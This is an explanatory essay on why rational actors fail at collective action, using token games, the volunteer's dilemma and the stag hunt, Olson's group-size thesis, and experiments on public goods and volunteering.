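# Why rational actors fail at collective action, and when communication or a shared strategy helps

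## What a collective action problem is

A collective action problem is a situation in which every member of a group would gain from joint effort, but their individual choices fail to produce it. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, whaling countries knowingly killed blue and fin-back whales faster than the animals could breed, until both species were close to extinction. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987) recounts in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* that seventeen countries had set up an International Whaling Commission after the Second World War to limit the catch, but the commission had no enforcement power. Its members often could not agree on the quotas that biologists recommended, and some countries broke the limits they had agreed on. Profits fell, and by 1968 only Japan and the Soviet Union were still in the business.

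This could happen without any country acting foolishly. A fleet that caught fewer whales bore the whole cost itself but shared the benefit, more whales in later years, with every other fleet. A healthy stock was a public good for the whalers, meaning a benefit that everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. Free-riding is taking such a benefit while contributing little or nothing.

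Definitions of a public good vary. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, requires only that nobody can feasibly withhold the good from the rest of the group once one member has it. Taylor also requires the good to be at least partly indivisible, so that one person's use leaves something for the others. Whales fail that test because a whale caught by one fleet is gone, so Taylor treats fisheries as a neighbouring case with the same incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features that various authors have used, no two of them equivalent. Olson's condition accounts for most of the incentive to free-ride, because members who do nothing still benefit.

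Definitions of "collective action problem" differ in breadth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term for cases where the members' interests conflict. It treats coordination problems separately. In those, people want the same thing but fail to get it because they lack information, as when two friends trying to meet wait at different cathedrals. Taylor's definition is broader and covers any situation in which rational egoists are unlikely to succeed in cooperating for their common interests. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about remedies, because a group that has failed cannot always tell from the result which kind of problem it had.

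### Four players with ten tokens each

Four players each have 10 tokens. Each player decides how many to put into a common pool, without seeing what the others do, and keeps the rest. A banker multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing.

If all four give everything, the pool of 40 tokens grows to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody gives, each ends with 10. If three give and one keeps, the pool of 30 grows to 48 and each player receives 12, so the free-rider, who kept 10, ends with 22. If only one gives, the pool of 10 grows to 16 and each player receives 4, which is all the giver ends with.

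These final amounts are the players' payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, and for now we assume each player cares only about tokens. Each token given to the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, 1.6 in total, so the player who gives it loses 0.6 and the group as a whole gains 0.6.

Since the loss per token is the same whatever the others do, keeping all ten always beats giving all ten by 6 tokens:

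| Other players who give everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from keeping | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Payoff from giving | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Game theorists call keeping a dominant action because it earns a player the most whatever the others do. When all four players keep, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who switched to giving would fall from 10 to 4. Everyone giving is not an equilibrium, because any player could go from 16 to 22 by keeping instead. Yet it leaves every player better off than the equilibrium does, with 16 rather than 10. The two-player version of this game is the prisoner's dilemma.

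When all four keep their tokens, nobody is free-riding in the strict sense, because there is no good to free-ride on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this outcome, in which the good is never produced, from the one in which some members contribute and others benefit without contributing, though the same incentive causes both.

A rational player here is simply one who chooses the action with the highest payoff to them, given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs can be mistaken, and the payoff doesn't have to be selfish. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, states that proper payoffs capture all of a player's motives, and that if the numbers in a game stand only for money, a rational player may well cooperate out of concern for the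 other player's income.

Members of a group have no dilemma if they care enough about each other. Suppose each of four players values a token in another player's hands at a fraction *a* of a token in their own. Giving a token costs the giver 1 and returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.4 to each of the other three. A player therefore prefers to give when 0.4 + 1.2*a* is more than 1, which means when *a* is more than one half. If all four care more than half as much about every other member as about themselves, giving is the dominant action for each of them. Taylor makes a similar point about norms. If people have absorbed a norm so fully that they prefer to follow it without any threat of punishment, there was no collective action problem to solve.

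That is a lot of concern to expect people to have for strangers, and the required level rises as the return on each token falls. The number is still useful because people in experiments do not always act as if they cared only about their own tokens.

### The same good, produced in three ways

In the game so far, every token counts equally, but many joint efforts work differently. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses the example of a city's defence. The city may have one wall whose strength depends on the total effort of its builders, or one that is only as good as its lowest point. Or it may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

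The token game can follow all three patterns if the payout rule changes. When the banker multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it four ways, each player receives 1.6 times the *average* contribution. If each player instead receives 1.6 times the *highest* contribution, a single volunteer can supply the whole good. If the payout is based on the *lowest* contribution, everyone has to take part. The tokens, the multiplier and the cost of giving stay the same. To keep things simple, each player now gives either all ten tokens or none.

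| | Public goods dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player receives 1.6 times | the average contribution | the highest contribution | the lowest contribution |
| Payoff to each if all give | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Payoff to each if none gives | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff to a lone free-rider | 22 | 26 | 10 |
| Payoff to a lone contributor | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| A player does best to give | never | only if nobody else gives | only if everyone else gives |

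The middle column is a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one costly act by anyone benefits everyone, so each player prefers that someone else acts. A player should give if they expect nobody else to, since 16 is better than 10, but keep if they expect someone else to give, since 26 is better than 16. Neither action is therefore dominant. The danger is that all four wait for each other, but two players may also both give, in which case the second gift adds nothing. The group does best with exactly one volunteer, for a total of 94 tokens, against 64 when everybody gives and 40 when nobody does.

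In the stag hunt, nobody is tempted to free-ride. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Keeping the tokens is like hunting the hare and earns a certain 10. Giving them is like hunting the stag and earns 16 if the other three players also give, but nothing if even one keeps. Everyone earns the most when all four give, so no player would then gain by keeping. But a player who doubts the others can rationally keep, and four players who doubt each other will all keep, even though each would have preferred that they all give.

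All three games can end with four people holding 10 tokens each, so an observer who saw only the result could not tell which game they had played. In the first game, the players always had a reason to hold back. In the second, they could not work out who should act, and in the third, they were not confident enough that the others would act.

Enough concern for others removes the problem in the first game, but it helps much less in the other two. In the volunteer's dilemma, a second gift helps nobody, so even a generous player wants to give only if no one else will, and four generous players still have to work out which of them will give. In the stag hunt, giving while someone else holds back costs the giver 10 tokens and benefits no one. A generous player is more willing to take that risk, because success would also benefit the other three, but still does not know what they will do.

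Taylor argues that theorists have relied too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, and that important classes of public goods problems look more like assurance games (the family that includes the stag hunt) or, especially, like chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. The volunteer's dilemma is closely related to chicken. If Taylor is right, some cooperation is more likely than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, even among people who meet only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a free-rider problem that the prisoner's dilemma does not fit. Someone may gain by not contributing to a police force that millions support, yet would join a local vigilante group if there were no police. In a prisoner's dilemma, not contributing would be the best choice in both cases.

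Experiments support the idea that the way contributions combine affects behaviour. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding where the lowest contribution sets the result and the most where the highest does, and their experiments supported this. However, their subjects moved in sequence. Varian's analysis shows that the lowest-contribution game has a range of equilibria, good and bad, when players choose at the same time, but only the best survives when one moves first and the other can see the move. This is because the first player knows that the second will match any sensible effort. Moving in sequence removes the doubt that makes a stag hunt hard, so the good results in that condition are only weak evidence of how people behave when they must choose without seeing each other.

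All three games also assume that the players know one another's payoffs. If players don't know what the others would give up by contributing, or how much the others value the good, another problem can arise, however the contributions combine.

### Olson, Schelling and the question of talk

David Hume described the problem in 1739–40, before game theory existed. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The problem became a central topic in social science with Olson's 1965 book. Olson argued that individual self-interest does not imply that people with a common interest will act together to further it. Theories of labour unions, Marxian accounts of class and the study of pressure groups in American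 political science had assumed that they would, much as a single person acts on a personal interest, and this had seemed to follow from self-interest.

Olson's entry "collective action" in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports of their crop. A single farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organization that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. So he has no reason to pay, however much he wants the tariff. Olson's 1965 book adds that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, even though citizens may be patriotic and may badly need law and order. Olson made exceptions for quite small groups and for groups that can coerce their members or reward them individually. Even so, the political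 scientist Elinor Ostrom notes, his argument was soon called the "zero contribution thesis".

In the preface to the 1971 edition, Olson thanked the economist Thomas Schelling above all his other critics. Schelling's own work is mostly about the other two games. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he shifted the focus of game theory from contests like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to situations where people have both common and conflicting interests. In some of his experiments, the participants' interests didn't conflict. He asked pairs of people to name a positive whole number each, with a prize if they named the same one. Any number would win if both people named it, and they had no logical reason to prefer any of them, but most people chose 1 because it stands out.

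Schelling also saw that mistrust can undo an outcome everyone wants. A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a numerical example with the same structure, involving two countries. Peace is worth 4 to each country and war 2, while a country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and leaves the neighbour with 0. Neither country gains by attacking if it trusts the other to stay peaceful. Schelling thought that fully rational players with no uncertainty about each other would settle on peace, though not all game theorists agree. He also thought that a little nervousness could be enough to undo that peace.

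Letting people talk may solve some collective action problems but not others. Olson held that large groups will fail "even when there is unanimous agreement" about the common good and how to reach it. Taylor explains why, using open fisheries and pastures as an example. The users might all promise restraint, but without some form of coercion they have no more incentive to keep the promise than they had to show restraint before making it. In Schelling's coordination games, however, talk may be all that the players lack.

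The dispute is about what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that don't themselves change anyone's payoff, aren't binding and can't be verified. Suppose the four players have a minute together before they choose, and each says "I will give all ten." In the public goods dilemma, keeping the tokens still earns a player exactly 6 more than giving them, and a player who believes the other three can expect 22 if he breaks his own promise. In the volunteer's dilemma, only one player needs to give, so the players would do better to agree on who it will be. In the stag hunt, a player who believes the others will want to give too, but this helps only if words alone are enough to create that belief.

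## Free-riding and the size of the group

In the four-player token game, a player who gives a token to the pool gets 0.4 tokens back. This number is the marginal per-capita return, meaning what a contributor personally gets back from each unit contributed. It and the number of players are enough to derive the free-rider result for a group of any size. Call the return *m* and the number of players *n*, and suppose everyone starts with the same number of tokens. Each player's payoff is then

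payoff = tokens kept + *m* × (all tokens in the pool).

Giving one more token changes the giver's payoff by *m* − 1, whatever the others do. If *m* is below 1, giving nothing is a dominant action for a player who cares only about tokens. The same token pays *m* to each of the *n* players, so it changes the group's total by *mn* − 1. If *mn* is above 1, the group does best when everyone gives everything. Both conditions hold when *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1. They hold in the example, where *m* is 0.4, 1/*n* is 0.25, and *mn* is 1.6, the banker's multiplier.

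A game of this form is called a linear public goods game. Playing it ten times instead of once doesn't change the result if all the players are selfish, know this about each other and know which round is the last. Nobody gives in round ten, so giving in round nine can't earn a player anything in round ten. Nobody gives in round nine either, then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

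The result also doesn't depend on group size. A selfish player keeps everything whether the group has four members or four million. To argue that large groups do worse than small ones, we need a case where a member might be willing to pay for some of the good alone.

### Buying light for a shared lane

Suppose some households share a private lane and can pay for street lighting by the hour. An hour of light costs 80 cents. When the lane already has *G* hours of light a night, each household values more light at 100 − 10*G* cents an hour. This value falls as *G* rises because light matters most in the early evening.

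A household living alone on the lane buys light until another hour is worth only the 80 cents it costs. When the lane has *G* hours of light, another hour is worth 100 − 10*G* cents to the household, so it stops at 2 hours. If three more households with the same tastes move in, none of them buys any light, because the lane already has 2 hours and more is worth less than 80 cents an hour to each of them. But an extra hour now benefits four households, so together they would gain from more light until 4 × (100 − 10*G*) = 80, at 8 hours.

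The efficient amount of a public good is thus the one at which everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, at least when the taxes that pay for the good don't distort people's other choices. Economists call it the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, whose 1954 paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" stated mathematically a theory he traced to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. People who decide separately compare the marginal cost with only their own marginal benefit, so they provide too little of the good.

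The token game is an extreme case of this because the marginal benefits never fall. Contributing a token always costs a player more (1) than it returns to that player (0.4), but less than it returns to the whole group (1.6).

### Olson's argument about size

Olson concluded in his 1965 book that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest." He later explained why in a dictionary entry, starting with an industry of two equal firms that both want a tax loophole. Each firm gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be enough to make some lobbying worthwhile. Each firm's lobbying also noticeably affects the other's profits, so the two have a reason to bargain until they reach the amount that is best for both. In a group of ten, a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million, a millionth. In a group that large, one member's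 failure to contribute has no perceptible effect on anyone else, so members have no such reason to bargain. Olson called such groups "latent".

As evidence, Olson points to groups that have an obvious common interest but no organization to pursue it. In every major country, most consumers belong to no organization that works mainly for consumers. The unemployed are not organized anywhere, and neither are most taxpayers or most of the poor.

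Olson described two main ways a group can still provide the good. One is to be a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. Suppose one of the four households on the lane keeps a shop and values light at 150 − 10*G* cents an hour. The shopkeeper buys 7 hours. The other three, who would each have bought 2 hours if they lived alone, now buy none. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", and he saw it in military alliances, in cartels and in cities where municipalities of very different sizes share services. The lane still falls short of the efficient amount, which is now 9.25 hours, but by much less than before.

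The other solution is a selective incentive, a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a person has contributed. In the token game, a reward of more than 0.6 tokens for each token given would make giving everything the dominant action. Olson's examples are mostly less direct. Labour unions often make membership a condition of employment. Farm organizations in the United States get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer publications, referrals and insurance. Olson thought that setting up and running such schemes usually took ingenious leadership and a long time, and that it was easier for people who were already well placed. The unemployed, for instance, have no workplace to picket and can't make membership a condition of a job.

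### What happens to the total

Olson's conclusion contains several claims that need not all be true together: that each member gives less in a larger group, that the total amount of the good falls, and that the total falls further short of the efficient amount. On the lane with identical households, going from four households to ten has these effects:

| | 4 households | 10 households |
|---|---|---|
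| Average hours bought per household | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total hours bought | 2 | 2 |
| Efficient number of hours | 8 | 9.2 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 7.2 |

Each household gives less on average and the shortfall grows, but the total stays the same.

The total stays exactly the same because the example assumes that each hour of light a neighbour buys replaces an hour the household would have bought itself. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, noted that Olson's book made the same assumption. More realistically, a household whose neighbours pay for light has money left over and will spend some of it on extra light. It cuts its own purchases by less than the neighbours add, so the total rises as the group grows. Congestion works in the opposite direction, because when more people share a good that gets used up, it is worth less to each of them. Chamberlin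 showed that the total rises with group size for "inclusive" goods, which more people can enjoy without leaving less for the rest, and falls for "exclusive" goods, which they have to divide. His argument does not challenge Olson's claim about the growing shortfall.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, draw a similar distinction between goods that cost more when more people share them and goods that don't. Suppose a university department needs one shared computer terminal for every two members. A member who buys one from a research grant supplies a fifth of what a department of 10 needs, but only a fiftieth of what a department of 100 needs, so Olson is right about this kind of good. In their example of a connection to an outside computer network, however, the fee is the same however many people use it. If one user in a hundred has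 both the interest and the money to pay the whole fee, about 10% of computer centres with 10 users will have such a person, about 60% of those with 100 users, and practically all of those with 1,000.

Large groups may need fewer contributors than small ones. Oliver and Marwell imagine a $125 software package whose users are willing to give $5 on average. If everyone would give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If a few would give much more than the rest, the smallest number of people who could cover the cost is 15 in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more unusually generous people. Oliver and Marwell think most lobbying and campaigning is like this, because a campaign for a law costs its organizers the same however many people the law will benefit. They also cite studies in which population size was the best predictor of riots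 and student protests.

However, they treat the amount each person is willing to give as fixed. This leaves out the temptation to wait for someone else, which may well be stronger when there are more people to wait for. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study a case where that temptation decides the outcome. Their subject is a threshold public good, one that is provided only if enough members contribute. Everyone gains 1 if at least *k* members contribute, and each contributor pays a cost *c* whether or not the effort succeeds. The members are identical and can't arrange who will contribute, so each contributes with the same probability *p*. In an equilibrium where people sometimes contribute, *p* has to be such that a member is indifferent between contributing and not, which means that the chance of one's own contribution being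 decisive must equal *c*. When two contributors are needed, this condition is

(*n* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2) = *c*.

Suppose a good needs two contributors, and contributing costs each of them a fifth of the benefit. In the best equilibrium where all members contribute with the same probability, each member of a group of 4 contributes with a probability of 69%, and the group succeeds 91% of the time. In a group of 10, the probability of contributing is 27% and the success rate is 79%. In a group of 100, they are under 3% and 73%. Nöldeke and Peña prove that both the chance of success and the members' expected payoffs always fall with group size in this type of equilibrium, until the group is too large to provide the good at all. (The chance of success also falls with size in the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough.) This supports Olson even for a good that costs no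 more when more people share it. But the result depends on the members having no way to settle who will act. If any two of them could agree to contribute, the size of the group wouldn't matter.

### Groups that compete with each other

Many of Olson's examples are lobbies, and a lobby often has to beat a rival. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, model this as a contest in which a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize may be something that every member of the winning group enjoys in full, such as a tariff rate, something they have to divide, such as money, or a mixture of the two. The result depends on how quickly each person's cost rises with effort.

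Suppose a group of 40 competes with a group of 10. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, give formulas for a contest between two groups, from which the larger group's chance of winning works out as follows:

| Cost of a member's effort grows with | Prize that members divide | Prize that each enjoys in full |
|---|---|---|
| the effort itself | 20% | 50% |
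| its square | 50% | 67% |
| its cube | 61% | 72% |

Olson's prediction holds in the top left corner, where costs are proportional to effort and members divide the prize. With quadratic costs, the larger group does as well as the smaller one even when members divide the prize, and it does better if costs rise any faster or if any part of the prize is public. This is because each member of the smaller group works harder, so the last units of effort cost them more, while the larger group spreads its effort over more people. Each member of the larger group still does less in all six cases.

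How quickly the burden of contributing rises depends on what people contribute. Esteban and Ray argue that each extra hour is harder to give up than the last, since a day has only 24 hours, and that the same is true of money for people who can't borrow easily. They therefore expect battles over welfare or public job training to involve large groups, while groups lobbying for tariffs or tax cuts can stay small because their members can pay instead of working. Cheikbossian and Fayat find that a larger group can also win more often when each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, if the members' efforts reinforce each other strongly enough. They give the example of street demonstrations, whose strength people judge by how many turn up.

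A larger group may win more often without making its members better off. In Esteban and Ray's model, when the winning group has to divide the whole prize among its members, members of larger groups always have lower expected payoffs because each gets a smaller share of a win.

So Olson's claim about individual effort holds up best. His claim about the total depends on the kind of good, the cost of effort, and whether people can tell who ought to act.

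### Laboratory groups of 4 to 100

All these models assume that people act on their own material interest. Experiments with the token game show that many people don't, at least at first. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the typical ten-round experiment with a small group, people begin by giving 30% to 50% of their tokens on average, then give less as the rounds go on.

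Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested whether this changes in larger groups. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds and couldn't talk to the group through the computer. Most of the experiments ran over several weeks and paid in extra course credit, and anyone who missed a round counted as giving nothing. When *m* was 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. When *m* was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. Three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more, so the course credit doesn't explain the result.

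Keeping *m* fixed makes the pool far more productive as the group grows. At *m* = 0.30, a token put in the pool is worth 1.2 tokens to a group of 4 and 30 to a group of 100. In Olson's argument, each person's share shrinks as the group grows, so this isn't quite the comparison he had in mind. Weimann and colleagues came closer to testing his argument by linking laboratories at four German universities, so up to 100 people could play at once with a very small *m*. Each player had €1.20 to divide in each of ten rounds, and there were eight groups of each kind. Nine of the sixteen largest groups had only 89 to 99 players because some people didn't turn up.

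| Players | *m* | Value to the group of €1 given | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | €2.00 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | €1.20 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | €2.40 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | €2.00 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | €4.00 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good in the same way as small ones. They compare the groups of 8 with the groups of 100 that had *m* = 0.04, and the average contributions, 27% and 23%, do not differ significantly. But a euro given was worth €4.00 to those groups of 100 and only €2.00 to the groups of 8. When it was worth €2.00 to both, the groups of 100 gave only half as much as the groups of 8. This seems fairly good evidence for a milder version of Olson's thesis, that spreading the same total benefit over more people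 reduces giving but doesn't stop it.

It is also hard to blame group size alone for the free-riding in the table, because at the same *m*, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when the advantage of everyone giving is easier to see. They measure this by how far *m* exceeds 1/*n*, the return above which giving benefits the group. The difference is 0.01 both for groups of 100 with *m* = 0.02 and for groups of 20 with *m* = 0.06, and the two gave nearly the same amount, 13% and 12%. The researchers thought of this measure after seeing their first results, but then ran eight more sets of experiments to test it. It predicted giving better than the alternatives in most of their analyses.

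These results count only partly against Olson. In round one, large groups gave far more than selfish players would in theory, but by round ten the groups with *m* = 0.02 were giving 3% or 4%, which is close to what he would have expected. The experiments also leave out much of what he thought helped small groups. No player gained enough from the public good to make it worth paying for alone, and players could not meet face to face or put social pressure on one another. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that an anonymous game describes large groups better than small ones.

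### People who give if others give

Isaac and colleagues considered several explanations for why people don't behave as the theory predicts. Players may need time to learn that keeping pays more, or they may care about something other than their own earnings. An experiment with the same return as the four-player example, *m* = 0.4, helps distinguish between these explanations.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had 44 students in Zurich play once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. All the students first answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly. Each then decided how much to give, and also filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of each whole number of tokens from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen player in each group gave the amount listed in their table for the average the other three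 had actually given, so every entry could cost the player real money. A selfish player should have written 0 for all 21 entries.

Thirteen students contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. Twenty-two, called conditional cooperators, gave more when the others gave more. Most of them gave a little less than the others did, and only four matched the others exactly. Six students raised their contributions until the others' average reached about half the tokens, then lowered them. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Since they played only once, nobody could have been building a reputation or trying to encourage the others for later rounds.

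The dominance argument is correct about tokens, but people don't want only tokens. Adding generosity to the argument doesn't explain conditional cooperation. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that altruism and "warm glow", the pleasure of giving for its own sake, both predict that a person in this game gives the same amount whatever the others do. An altruist, for example, should always give everything or always give nothing, depending on how much they care about the others. Conditional cooperators instead want to match the others. For them, giving is best if the others give and keeping is best if the others keep, which makes the game much more like a stag hunt. Four people playing with the same tokens and rules may therefore face different problems because they want different things.

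This may also explain the decline. Suppose three players in a group of four each give the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they each give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Contributions in real groups usually fall more slowly, but one committed free-rider is enough to pull down the contributions of three people who were willing to cooperate. Contributions would also drift downwards without a free-rider if each member gave slightly less than the others' previous average. Fischbacher and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because they measured what people would do in a single round, not how a group changes over time.

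If the Zurich proportions held generally, about 30% of people would always give nothing. About a quarter of randomly formed groups of four would then include no such person, while a group of 100 would almost certainly include about thirty. Small groups should therefore differ more from one another than large ones, and in the German experiments they did. The standard deviation of average giving was 11 percentage points among the groups of 8 and 3 among the groups of 100 with *m* = 0.04.

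## Failures when cooperation could sustain itself

In the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt, unlike the public goods dilemma, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Purely selfish people could sustain it without enforcement once exactly one player volunteers or all the hunters join, so the difficulty is getting to that point.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Suppose *n* commuters pass a broken traffic light, an example from Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo's *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017). One phone call will get it repaired. The repair is worth *b* to each commuter, and calling costs the caller *c*, which is less than *b*. There are *n* equilibria in which one particular commuter calls and the rest drive on. But as with the threshold public good, the commuters are alike and can't arrange who will act, so consider the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone waits with the same probability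 *q*.

A commuter who calls gets *b* − *c* for certain. A commuter who waits gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). Waiting is therefore worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, calling and waiting must pay the same. If calling paid more, everyone would call, and each would then prefer to leave it to the others. If waiting paid more, nobody would call, and each would then prefer to do it. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

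*q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

Nobody calls if all *n* commuters wait, and the probability of that is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If a call costs a quarter of what the repair is worth, this works out as follows:

| Number of people | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person acts | 75% | 50% | 37% | 14% | 1.4% |
| Chance that nobody acts | 6% | 13% | 16% | 21% | 25% |

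In a larger group, each person acts less often and, more surprisingly, the group fails more often, even though more people could make the call. A person is willing to act only if the chance that all the others wait is at least *c*/*b*, here 25%. In equilibrium, that chance is exactly 25%, whatever the size of the group. The chance that nobody acts is this 25% multiplied by the person's own chance of waiting, which gets closer to one as the group grows.

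Nöldeke and Peña note that the expected payoff in this equilibrium is always *b* − *c*, whatever the group size. A person would get the same payoff by volunteering, so uncertainty about what the others will do cancels the whole advantage of having them there. In the four-player token version, where a lone volunteer ended with 16 tokens and each free-rider with 26, each player would give with a probability of about 15%, and nobody would give 53% of the time. The group would earn 64 tokens on average, against 94 if exactly one player gave. If the players had a way to hold a lottery to choose the volunteer, they would recover the other 30 tokens.

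### Experiments with one volunteer

The prediction resembles the bystander effect in psychology, in which a person is less likely to help in an emergency when more people are present. Research on the effect grew rapidly after press reports that almost 40 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 without calling the police. As Kopányi-Peuker (2018) recounts in *Yes, I'll do it*, later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. In one of the best-known early experiments, each group had only one real participant, and the rest were the experimenters' assistants. This design can show that individuals hold back, but it can't measure how often a group of real people would leave a victim without help.

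Kopányi-Peuker tested whole groups with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, who played once, for cash, without communicating. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. The symmetric equilibrium's predictions are in brackets:

| Group size | 3 | 15 | 39 | About 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who volunteered, cost €5 | 31% (29%) | 20% (5%) | 23% (2%) | 21% (0.7%) |
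| Members who volunteered, cost €8 | 20% (11%) | 11% (2%) | 23% (0.6%) | 18% (0.2%) |
| Groups with a volunteer, cost €5 | 67% (65%) | 100% (52%) | 100% (51%) | 100% (50%) |
| Groups with a volunteer, cost €8 | 41% (28%) | 100% (21%) | 100% (20%) | 100% (20%) |

The theory fits the results well for groups of three at the lower cost, but badly for large groups. Deadlock was common only in the smallest groups. There were only two groups of 39 and two of about 100, but when around a fifth of members volunteer, a group that size is almost certain to succeed. The groups of 15 all succeeded partly by luck. At the higher cost, 11% of their members volunteered, so about one group in six should have had no volunteer, but all six had at least one.

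People also earned more by volunteering more often than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. At the higher cost, groups of 15 earned more than four times the equilibrium amount, because a few unneeded volunteers cost much less than having none.

Practice doesn't necessarily make people behave as the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had groups of 2 to 12 play the game 20 times. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. Giving small groups time to wait doesn't eliminate the deadlock either. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one player to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups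 succeeded, two thirds of them only at the last moment.

Goeree and colleagues explain the success of their larger groups by adding noise to the equilibrium, so that people usually choose the better action but sometimes don't. A little noise has a large effect in a large group. In the traffic-light example, in the equilibrium without noise, each of 100 commuters calls with a probability of 1.4%, and the light goes unreported a quarter of the time. If each calls with a probability of 5% instead, it goes unreported only 0.6% of the time.

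Some apparent noise may come from people who like to help. Bergstrom and colleagues gave $10 to every member of a group except one, and let the others volunteer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky member would receive almost as much. Only the first volunteer would pay, so someone who just wanted the unlucky member to get the money should have waited until the last moment in case somebody else paid. Yet between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on how much it cost and whether the group would learn who had paid. Bergstrom and colleagues call them "let-me-do-it" types. If 15% of people are like this, a random group of ten will include none of them about 20% of the time, and a group of thirty less than 1% of the time. These participants were helping a stranger, though, and the share may be different when the volunteer also benefits.

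### Teams of 3, 30 and 300 workers

Outside the laboratory, team size may not affect volunteering. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform to rate 30 forum comments, partly on whether they contained hate speech. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. After finishing, each could volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team volunteered, everyone on the team received a €0.90 bonus, which did not increase with more volunteers.

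Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered to do the extra work, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300. A repetition with 2,733 workers gave almost the same result. The workers had noticed that they could free-ride, since more of them (68%) did the extra work when the bonus depended only on their own decision. When there was no bonus, 27% did it. Almost all the workers (93%) also correctly recalled the size of their team.

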